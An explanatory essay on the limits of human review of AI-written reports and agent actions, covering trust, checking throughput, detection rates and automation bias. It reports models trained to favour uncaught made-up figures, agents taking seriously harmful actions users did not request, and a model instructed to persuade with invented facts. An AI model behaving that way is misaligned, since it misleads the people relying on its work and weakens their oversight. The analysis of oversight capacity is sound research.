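# How much human review AI-written work can realistically receive

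## What is the difference between checking a piece of work and trusting it?

Human review of AI-written work is everything a person does to a finished report, program or research result from an AI system before accepting, correcting or rejecting it. Writing a document used to take longer than reading it, so a careful reader could roughly keep up with a careful writer. A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, can finish a report in the time its reader needs for the first few pages. The reader then has to decide how much to verify and how much to take on trust, and people may call the result a "review" whatever the reader decides.

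Suppose one person receives twenty AI-written reports a day, each 3,000 words long with forty checkable claims, and has six hours of concentrated attention to give them. That allows eighteen minutes for each report, or 27 seconds for each of the 800 claims if the person only checked claims. If a manager asks in the evening whether the person has reviewed all twenty, an honest "yes" could mean at least four things. The person may have read the reports for sense, checked their claims against sources, redone the work, or signed the reports off.

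### What each kind of review can find

Suppose one of the twenty reports recommends that a town replace its diesel buses with electric ones.

Reading for sense means checking whether the text is coherent. A reader can find contradictions this way (sixty buses on the first page, eighty on the fourth), as well as conclusions that do not follow and figures that are out by a factor of a thousand. A reader who knows about buses will find more errors, because they can compare the report with knowledge that did not come from the AI system that wrote it. But readers will miss a false claim that is plausible and consistent with the rest of the text. If the report says the buses lose 20 per cent of their range in winter and the true figure is 35, the sentence makes equal sense with either number.

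Checking claims against sources would catch that error. The reviewer opens the trial that the report cites and looks for the figure. This exposes invented references, misread tables, dropped qualifications, and summer results presented as winter ones. But the reviewer can only check claims that the report makes. All forty claims in the bus report could be true even if the assistant left out that the depot's electricity connection cannot charge the fleet overnight. Selective citation is a milder form of the same problem. If five trials exist and the assistant cites only the three favourable ones, all three citations pass. Checking claims also misses bad framing. The town may have wanted to know how to make its public transport cheaper, and a flawless comparison of electric bus models does not answer that.

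To find omissions reliably, someone has to redo the work, at least in outline, by starting again from the question without the report in hand and then comparing results. They would make their own list of what matters, which may well include the depot. How much they find depends on how independent their attempt is, since someone who starts from the assistant's headings and bibliography will tend to leave out what the assistant left out. If the two versions disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong. Redoing a report also takes roughly as much work as writing it by hand, which is the work the person wanted to avoid by using an assistant.

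Signing off on a report records that a named person takes responsibility for it and allows other people to act on it, but unlike checking, it doesn't find errors. Having to answer for the report may make the signer read it more carefully beforehand, but the signature doesn't show whether they spent eighteen seconds or eighteen minutes on it.

### Every check rests on some trust

Checking a claim means comparing it with evidence that does not depend on the author's word. Trusting a claim means accepting it unchecked because of what is known about its source. Most reviews mix the two, often in a single step. The reviewer who finds the winter figure in the cited trial has checked that the assistant reported it correctly, but is trusting the trial itself. They accept the figure without repeating the trial or checking its meters, because a competent-looking team measured it and a journal published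 it.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that knowledge normally depends on trusting others who have evidence we lack. If person A has evidence for a proposition and person B has none, B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the proposition is then rational, even if B could never have gathered the evidence and could not follow it if A explained it. B's reasons show that A has done the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for the proposition. A chain of such appeals can therefore be sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

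Hardwig calls the idea that a responsible person should think for themselves a romantic ideal. A talented person could avoid depending on any one expert, but someone who tried to avoid depending on all of them would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Scientists do not follow the ideal either, since they repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems wrong. Most footnotes, he adds, are appeals to authority. His main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about fifty person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps fifty more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 suitable events, and one group spent about sixty person-years on its share. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced.

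Much of this helps the person with twenty reports. Someone who refused to accept anything unchecked would finish the day with a well-founded opinion of one or two reports and no opinion of the others. But B is entitled to trust A because B has good reason to think that A did the inquiry, and that condition is harder to meet here than in physics. When a physicist cites a measurement, there is usually a laboratory that made it. When a language model writes a sentence with a reference, it may have opened the source and copied the figure, or it may have generated a plausible figure and reference. The two sentences can be identical, but in the second case nobody in the chain has evidence. Looking up a citation is therefore a narrower check than people tend to assume, but a more useful one, because it shows whether there was an inquiry behind the claim, even though it leaves open whether the claim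 is true.

How much a reviewer can check also depends on what they know. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument directly and will discover the bias. Twenty reports a day will rarely all fall within one person's field. A transport engineer who reviews the bus report as a peer will be a layperson when reviewing a report on pension law, and can do little except ask whether its sources exist and look respectable before signing it in the same way.

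(Whether B *knows* the proposition in such a case, or only believes it rationally, is a further dispute. Hardwig offered two options: people can know things vicariously, or only the community as a whole knows them. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, later proposed a way in which belief held on trust can be justified and amount to knowledge.)

### Trust without reasons

In that account, B has reasons for trusting A. But people do a good deal of their trusting without reasons, or after forgetting them. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust in which a person tends to accept what a source says on some subject straight away, and to brush off questions about doing so. This attitude comes in degrees, and strong enough evidence can break it. It also differs from reliance. A walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground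 at every step but keeps testing it, and so does not trust it. A novice climber may know that modern ropes hold and still not trust the rope, because they cannot stop thinking about it.

Many philosophers would not call this trust. Since Annette Baier's work in the 1980s, the usual view has been that a person can rely on an object, but that only an agent can be trusted or betray someone. Nguyen does not reject that kind of trust, but argues that an unquestioning kind exists alongside it. He is less confident in the details of his account than in the claim that this attitude is real. His version has a practical advantage for AI-written reports because it applies to a rope as well as to a doctor. It lets us ask whether a reader has stopped questioning the assistant without first settling whether the assistant is an agent or means well.

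A general belief that AI is fallible does little to protect anyone. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who spends her career studying the failures of human memory but still trusts her own memory of an appointment time enough to act on it without hesitation. Similarly, a person with twenty AI-written reports may sincerely say that these systems make mistakes and still accept one report after another. The belief helps only if it leads them to question specific figures in the reports.

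How the novice climber gets over the fear is instructive here. In a training method that Nguyen describes, the climber jumps off the wall a short way above the last anchor, again and again, until being caught becomes boring. A reviewer can arrive at the same boredom after a month of reports that caused no trouble. The difference is that every fall tests the rope. Accepting a report unchecked tests nothing, and an error in it may take a year to surface or never surface at all, so the reviewer's confidence can grow without any evidence behind it. (What would count as evidence is a separate question.)

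Nguyen does not want people to give up the efficiency of this kind of trust. Limited minds have to settle some matters in order to think about others. But trust saves effort by removing checks, which also makes people vulnerable and lets errors pass easily from one part of a system to the next. People trust more than individual statements. Those who trust a search engine let its ranking steer their attention, and those who trust a news site tend to adopt its division of the world into topics. This is why framing is so hard to catch in review. A reviewer who carefully questions every claim still accepts, without noticing, the assistant's choice of which claims to make.

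### Why more auditing may not help

An organisation that worries about this will probably ask for records, such as a review log, a checklist and a named approver for every report. The philosopher Onora O'Neill explains why that can fail in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a March 2009 lecture at Gresham College. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the recipient is trustworthy. Audits and other systems of accountability can help by giving people an incentive to perform well and by giving outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system may do only one of these, or neither. It can create perverse incentives, as when staff concentrate on completing a form instead of on the patient, or it can produce evidence that its intended readers cannot assess.

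O'Neill's example of the latter is the consent form in medicine. Doctors and researchers must get signatures on documents that patients often cannot understand. The signature protects the institution from liability but doesn't show whether the patient understood the document. O'Neill also points out that accountability in public life grew stronger over two or three decades while polls generally recorded falling public trust, which she takes as a hint that institutions have chosen the wrong remedy. This part of her case is weaker because, as she says herself, polls record attitudes and not trustworthiness, and some of the decline may be a fair response to real malpractice. Her main argument, which doesn't depend on the polls, is that a record helps people place trust well only if they can understand it and it bears on whether the work is sound.

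The log in the running example might read "20 of 20 reports reviewed by a human". That line doesn't show whether the reviewer compared 800 claims with their sources or skimmed twenty summaries. If the organisation also counts reports approved per day, it rewards skimming. A finer measure, such as the share of citations that lead to a real document, would be easy to understand and would expose some invented references, but a report can score perfectly on it while misstating every document it cites. An entry such as "compared the winter range figure with the trial; the trial gives 35 per cent, the report 20; corrected" is more useful to an outsider than either, because it records what the reviewer compared and found.

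### What a model learns from its reviewers

A human author under audit has a job and a reputation to lose. For a language model, the nearest thing to that incentive is training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model rates more highly.

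This procedure takes account of truth only through the reviewers' choices. The training favours answers that survive checking if reviewers check claims against sources, but it favours answers that read well if they only read for sense. The model is not penalised for a made-up figure that nobody catches, and the figure may even help its answer win against an honest statement that no trial has measured the effect. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Omissions are harder still to penalise, because a reviewer who compares two answers may not notice something that both leave out.

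An office worker's approvals may reach a developer's training data, depending on the product and its settings. The people developers pay to compare answers also have limited time, and they face much the same choice between reading and checking. For some kinds of work, a developer can replace part of these raters' judgement with an automatic test, such as running a program to see if it fails or using software to verify a formal proof, but nobody has such a test for whether a town should buy electric buses.

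## How many documents can one person check in a day?

The number of documents one person can check in a day depends on how much time the person has, how long a document takes to read and how long its claims take to check. If the person reads every document once and then checks some of its claims, the number is

N = B / (w/r + k·t)

where B is the review budget, meaning the minutes of concentrated attention the person has for review in a day. A document has w words, and the person reads r words a minute. They check k claims in each document, at an average of t minutes a claim. So w/r is the reading time per document and k·t is the checking time.

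For the person with twenty reports, B is 360 minutes and w is 3,000 words. At 238 words a minute, an average speed for adults, reading one report takes 12.6 minutes. Assume for now that checking a claim takes three minutes. Checking all forty claims then adds two hours, and the person finishes 2.7 reports a day. If the person checks only five claims in each report, each one takes 27.6 minutes and the person finishes thirteen a day. To finish all twenty, the person can spend only 18 minutes on each. That leaves 5.4 minutes after reading, enough to check fewer than two claims per report, or 36 of the 800 claims over the whole day.

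A person who only read the reports could finish 28 in a day. Twenty a day is therefore a reasonable workload for someone reading to see whether they make sense, but nobody could check every claim in twenty reports against its source in that time.

### Reading speed

The figure of 238 words a minute comes from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute* (2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It is the average for silent reading of English non-fiction, and most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Reading speed makes little difference to someone who checks all forty claims, since they finish 2.6 reports a day at the slow end of that range and 2.8 at the fast end. It matters much more to someone who has to finish twenty, because they have eight minutes left to check each report if they read 300 words a minute, but less than one if they read 175.

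These speeds are for people reading to understand, and some old evidence suggests that reading to find mistakes, as a reviewer does, is slower. Brysbaert describes tests in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word that spoiled the sense. They read about 309 words a minute when the paragraphs were at primary-school level, but averaged 212, 154 and 130 on tests with college-level paragraphs. At 154 words a minute, a 3,000-word report takes nineteen and a half minutes, more than the 18 available. The comparison is rough, since the students also spent time marking words and knew that every paragraph contained a mistake. The psychologist Miles Tinker objected to the harder tests because they made students trade speed against accuracy, but reviewers have to do that too.

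Speed reading doesn't help. Brysbaert cites a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

### How long a claim takes

Three minutes a claim is close to what researchers have measured under favourable conditions. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators each check the same 1,952 claims from AI-written answers to questions in Japanese. For each claim, an annotator read the question and the answer, went through up to ten web pages and recorded a verdict with the passage that supported it. The 5,856 checks took 294 hours, or about three minutes each.

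*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gives a similar figure for a different task. Its 22 participants checked an article about the film industry, using a dataset and four tools for analysing it. They took an average of 24.3 minutes to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes each. That includes time spent reading the article and thinking aloud for the researchers.

In both studies, someone had collected the evidence in advance. Niwa and colleagues also left out PDF files, because searching documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much, and their annotators did not use pages that required a login or payment. Annotators could give up on a claim, and 29 per cent of claims in the finished dataset are labelled "not enough information". A reviewer who wants to confirm the winter range of an electric bus has to find the trial first, and the figure may be in a table deep inside a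 PDF.

Sometimes the reviewer will not be able to get the source. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program that looks for the sources cited in scientific manuscripts. It retrieved the full text of 57.6 per cent of 992 references. The share was 86 per cent in computer science and only 35 per cent in biomedicine, and more than half of the missing works had no free copy anywhere on the web. The manuscripts tested had a median of 60.5 claims with citations, so forty is not excessive for a research report. At three minutes per claim, checking the median manuscript would take about three hours.

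Harder questions take much longer. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, fourteen university students spent over 400 hours verifying the evidence for 1,005 question-and-answer pairs, or about 24 minutes a pair. Each pair was closer to a small chain of claims than to a single claim, because the answer rested on several clues and the students had to mark the passage that supported each one. If the evidence fell short, they had to search for at least another 20 minutes before giving up. By contrast, crowdworkers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) took 129 seconds on average to annotate a short machine-written text.

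The table below shows how the answer for the running example changes with t, at 238 words a minute and six hours a day.

| Minutes per claim | Reports a day, checking all forty claims | Reports a day, checking five claims | Claims checked per report if the person reads all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
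| 15 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

Even at one minute per claim, which is faster than any of these measurements, the person can fully check only a third of the day's reports. At ten minutes per claim, fully checking one report takes longer than the day.

*FactReview* (2026) timed whole reviews and found similar numbers. Master's and PhD students with reviewing experience took an average of 95.6 minutes to review a research paper without help, which would allow just under four papers in a six-hour day. With a report from the AI tool under test, they took 24.8 minutes and identified more of the reference issues that the study counted. That would allow fourteen papers a day, but reviewers would spend part of that time judging what the tool had already found.

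Some claims also take much longer to check than the average. The volunteer fact-checkers' times in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) fell into two groups, probably because some claims were easy and others needed a detailed investigation. If thirty claims in the bus report take one minute each and the other ten take nine, the average is still three minutes. A reviewer who starts with the easy ones will have checked three quarters of the claims after half an hour, but will still have an hour and a half of work left. It would be useful to know in advance which claims are slow, but the volunteers were poor at judging how difficult a check was.

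Some ways of reducing t can also make the review less thorough. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than people who had the whole article, and judged about as accurately. Those who saw an AI-written explanation were also faster, but they caught fewer of the wrong answers. People given the paragraphs spent less time searching, while those given the explanation seem to have skipped some of the checking as well.

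### Limits in other kinds of inspection

In at least one occupation, the law limits how much a person may inspect in a day. US laboratories employ people to examine cell samples under a microscope for signs of cancer, as in cervical screening. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, allows each person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and requires them to spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who screens for only six hours may examine at most 75.

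Congress passed the law behind the regulation, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners at some laboratories were missing cancers. Patients had no way of knowing how fast someone had looked at their slide, because a negative result looks the same whether the screener was hurried or careful.

The regulation sets an absolute maximum of 100 slides a day and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set each screener's own limit, based partly on rechecking 10 per cent of the cases the screener called negative, and reassess it at least every six months. The laboratory must also record both slides and hours. This is better than a log of approved reports because each screener's permitted speed depends on evidence of how well they work at that speed.

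The number is open to argument. A document of proposed revisions from New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), contains a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day, or six minutes each. Limits are higher when a device helps the screener. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the federal limit predates such devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration set a maximum of 200 slides a day for the first one in 2003 and 170 for a later one.

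A slide is itself the evidence, while the reviewer of a report has to find the evidence for each claim. The figure of 4.8 minutes per slide is therefore no guide to how long a claim should take. But 18 minutes for a whole report seems short by comparison, since a screener working at the legal maximum would examine fewer than four slides in that time.

Review speeds for computer code are only rules of thumb, commonly a few hundred lines an hour for a careful inspection. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would cover 1,800 lines in six hours. The software researcher Martin Monperrus estimates that a competent developer writes a few hundred lines of carefully considered code in a day, so on these figures one reviewer could keep up with several colleagues. He adds that a language model produces as much in seconds. These estimates are rough, but the gap is so wide that better ones would hardly change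 the conclusion that one reviewer cannot keep up with a model.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Many people now give work to AI agents, systems that carry out a task of many steps on their own and come back with a result. The supervisor has to decide how many agents to keep running at once. Robotics researchers worked on the same problem twenty years ago and called the answer fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

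fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

Unattended time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and attention time is how long the operator then has to spend on it. If an agent runs unattended for 60 minutes and its result needs 15 minutes of review, one cycle lasts 75 minutes. Review takes a fifth of that, so one person can supervise five agents.

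The number of documents a person can review depends on how long each review takes, not on fan-out. At 15 minutes each, a person can review 24 in six hours, whatever the agents do. If the agents became four times as fast and finished in 15 minutes, fan-out would fall to two because each agent would return sooner, but the person would still review 24 results. Longer reviews reduce both numbers. If each agent returned a 3,000-word report and the person checked all forty of its claims, fan-out would be 1.5, and a second agent would spend much of its time waiting.

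Five agents is also an upper limit in practice. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) first measured unattended time by leaving a simulated robot alone until it reached its goal or stopped making progress. These figures were much too high. Real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often gave it shorter tasks because they did not trust it with longer ones. Measuring how long robots stayed active between users' commands gave better predictions.

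Olsen and Wood also divide attention time into four parts: choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the operator takes on more robots. If a supervisor of AI agents needs five minutes to recall each task before the 15 minutes of review, fan-out drops from five to four. The formula for documents also leaves out the time spent changing subject and writing down corrections. Allowing five minutes per report for this would reduce the thirteen reports a day to eleven.

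The calculation also assumes that the agents take turns. Five agents with 15 minutes of review each fill the 75-minute cycle, so one slow review delays all the others. If all five finish together, the last waits an hour before the person looks at its work. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) describes a related problem, in which two coding agents need the same person at the same moment, one of them to ask which time zone defines a business day in a daily sales report. If an agent asks a question it could have answered from the project's files, it may hold up another agent's question that only the person can answer.

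### What share of the work gets checked?

An organisation may care less about how many documents a person checks than about what fraction of the total that is. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple model of this. He separates execution, which is producing a first version of some work, from evaluation, which is judging whether it is correct and fit for use. The share of outputs that an organisation can check is

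φ = min{1, m + (1 − m)·V/(κG)}

G is the number of outputs, V is the human capacity for checking, and κ is the amount of that capacity each output needs. The term m is the share of checking that machines can do, however many outputs there are. The minimum caps the result at 100 per cent.

In Gan's example, machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of outputs doubles with the same number of people, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.4. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at 1.

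The formula for documents is the special case in which machines do no checking. With 360 minutes of capacity, 132.6 minutes per full check and twenty reports, the checked share is 0.14, or the same 2.7 reports out of twenty. With forty reports, it is 0.07. If software could do a fifth of the checking, such as confirming that references exist and that columns of figures add up, the shares would be 0.31 and 0.25. As the number of reports grows, the checked share approaches 0.2 because the human contribution approaches zero.

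The arithmetic rules out one person checking everything, but the few claims a person does check may still be worth the time if they reveal something about the others. Monperrus concludes from this kind of mismatch that people must not be the ones who check what AI produces, but the arithmetic does not establish that.

Gan notes that his model describes a limit on capacity and leaves out how often unchecked work is wrong and which outputs people choose to check. Reviewers also miss errors in work they check, so a checked share of 0.6 does not mean that they find 60 per cent of the errors. The model holds human capacity fixed, which is reasonable for a sudden increase in volume but not over several years. Gan finds that the number of reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since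 2022, and reviewers have reported less confidence in them. Each review may now contain less checking, so the number of reviews may overstate how well capacity has kept up.

Better AI systems could reduce the human time each output needs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a case where this happens but human effort still grows roughly in proportion to the size of the task. The paper starts from what practitioners report, not from timed observations, but the formula for documents behaves the same way. Doubling both the length of a report and the number of claims a person checks in it halves the number of reports they can finish. A better tool that halves the time per report would restore the original number, but another doubling of length and claims would halve it again.

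## How many errors does a careful reader catch?

A careful reader will still miss some of the errors in a report. The share they catch is called the detection rate. Measuring it requires knowing how many errors the report contains, so researchers usually plant the errors themselves.

### Planted errors in medical papers

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a large experiment with people who review papers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers took three published papers about randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors of method into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They received the papers one at a time over several months and had three weeks to return each review.

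*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent. The error they noticed most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the choice of treatment was not really left to chance. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not.

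Training helped a little. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package and a third got neither. Four fifths of the people at the workshop had expected their reviews to improve. On the second paper, two to three months later, the untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-study group 3.14. On the third paper, about six months after that, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well each group had done on the first paper.

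Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers may find about half an error more, out of nine, than untrained reviewers. This is probably not independent support, because the estimate comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, the same number that *Keep calm and carry on* gives for one of the three BMJ papers.

The 30 per cent figure may be too low. Some reviewers probably stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejecting a paper, and 76 per cent of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper despite missing most of its errors. A partial list may be enough for an editor who only needs a verdict, but someone who wants to correct a report and then use it needs the whole list. The figure could also be too high, because the reviewers knew they were in a study, and a few worked out that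 the errors were deliberate and looked harder. People who dropped out after the first paper had also found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

Smaller experiments also found that reviewers miss many errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes one from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another, in which 68 per cent of reviewers did not realise that a made-up paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Someone reading for meaning should notice that kind of error, and these readers reviewed papers for journals.

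An expert could find most of these errors on the page, without opening another document. The wrong winter range in the bus report is not that kind of error. For errors like it, the detection rate depends heavily on how many claims the person looks up. Suppose that checking a claim against its source exposes an error nine times out of ten, and that merely reading it exposes an error one time in five. The person with twenty reports reads them all and has time to check 36 of the 800 claims, or 4.5 per cent. If they choose the 36 at random, they catch

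0.045 × 0.9 + 0.955 × 0.2 = 0.23

or 23 per cent of the errors. Without any checks they would have caught 20 per cent. The checks are much better than the reading at finding errors, but there are too few of them to change the total by much.

### How attention falls during a session

The BMJ's reviewers judged three papers over most of a year, while people who supervise AI agents may make dozens of judgements in an afternoon. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people answer these requests.

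A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent). A classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each command, stopped 937 (89 per cent).

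The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The figures don't isolate the reason. The testers may have grown tired, or 50 harmless requests may have taught them to expect another. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the swap at random, so the testers who got as far as 50 requests may have been the ones who had been approving them fastest all along.

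Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier let through. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point. Testers would have been most useful on the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only six of those, or 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier stopped.

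In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that anyone is careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in which the classifier decided. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own mode.

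The experiment has limits too. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the results when announcing that it would become the default for many customers. The testers were not risking projects of their own. The 89 per cent figure has no accompanying false-alarm rate, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

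The main limitation in applying this result to reports is that the testers were judging commands. A programmer can often see that a command is dangerous by reading it, but a wrong figure in a report gives no such sign, so errors in reports may be harder to catch. On the other hand, people may read a report more carefully than a one-line request. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of preference, but they suggest that people stop and think about a plan. The detection rate for reports is therefore unlikely to be exactly 13.6 per cent. The decline over a session is more likely to carry over, so the twentieth report of the day may well be read less well than the first.

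### When errors become rare

The testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session, and rarity alone makes things easier to miss. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a simplified version of airport luggage screening. The searchers missed a much larger share of the tools when few pictures contained one than when half of them did. People who keep finding nothing tend to give up sooner on each new picture. The effect may be larger or smaller for text, but a reader who has just found fifty claims in a row to be correct could plausibly fall into the same habit.

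If that is right, a more accurate assistant has two effects on the work that leaves a reviewer's desk. There are fewer errors to begin with, and the reviewer notices a smaller share of them. With E errors in the work and a detection rate of d, the number left after review is

residual error = E × (1 − d)

and it can go either way. The table gives two invented cases, both for a day's 800 claims. In the first, one person reads the twenty reports. In the second, a team large enough to check every claim goes through them.

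| Who reviews | Assistant | Errors | Detection rate | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | Original | 80 | 30% | 24 | 56 |
| One reader | Better | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Team of checkers | Original | 80 | 90% | 72 | 8 |
| Team of checkers | Better | 40 | 70% | 28 | 12 |

The single reader now misses about seven errors, down from 56. They are more likely to miss any given error than before, but there are far fewer to find. But six hours of reading, which used to remove 24 errors, now removes fewer than one.

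More errors get past the team than before, even though the assistant makes half as many. The team members have relaxed and now miss 30 per cent of errors, up from 10 per cent.

A better assistant is most likely to do harm where people had been checking well. At worst, reviewers stop noticing anything, and every error the new assistant makes stays in. Even then, the single reader ends up with fewer errors than before if the new assistant makes fewer than 56, but for the team it must make fewer than eight. Reviewers who detect errors at about the rate of the BMJ's reviewers catch so few that paying less attention would make little difference.

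(All of this holds the amount of work constant. It also treats errors as equally hard to see, and a better assistant may get rid of the obvious ones first.)

### When the assistant has already given an answer

An assistant's answer can change a reader's own judgement, as well as contain errors the reader misses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Several recent experiments have looked for it in people who use language models.

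*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent of them did. ChatGPT's suggestions were free of errors for half of the doctors, while for the rest the researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions for three of the six cases. Patel, in a newsletter on medical technology, gives the average scores as 84.9 per cent with the error-free suggestions and 73.3 per cent with the flawed ones.

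The doctors were free to reject any suggestion, and their training did not fully protect them from the errors. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice, so some of the gap may be due to the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors.

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people with and without access to a chatbot on puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind but a little thought shows that it is wrong. The researchers had secretly set up the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), when people consulted the chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI if it was right and 15 points lower if it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people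 more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender: a person adopts the machine's answer in place of their own reasoning without noticing. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one operation but stays in charge of the problem. The participants had everything they needed to solve the puzzles, yet some who would have got the right answer alone did not get it with help. The 15-point drop matters for review because a reviewer who sees the assistant's answer first may also do worse than one who never sees it.

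The effect was smaller when participants were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback on each answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent under these conditions. Although that is a large gain, participants still failed to reject more than half of the wrong advice.

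Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong, and then answer again. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the good assistant much more than the bad one. When they had only the conversations to judge by, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent.

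Many people remained open to persuasion even after feedback. In the first experiment, 37 of the 123 students had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer to four questions in a row, and each time the student then saw the correct one. On the fifth question, 61 per cent of these 37 students still gave up their original answer after the assistant argued against it. The researchers had picked a question that the student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, so the assistant's influence was smaller than the 61 per cent suggests. The students also rated this assistant as frequently wrong, but that didn't tell them whether it was wrong on a particular question.

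Jones and colleagues instructed the model to persuade people and allowed it to invent facts, whereas ordinary assistants get no such instructions. The condition without feedback, however, is close to office work, where people seldom learn soon afterwards whether a report they approved was right.

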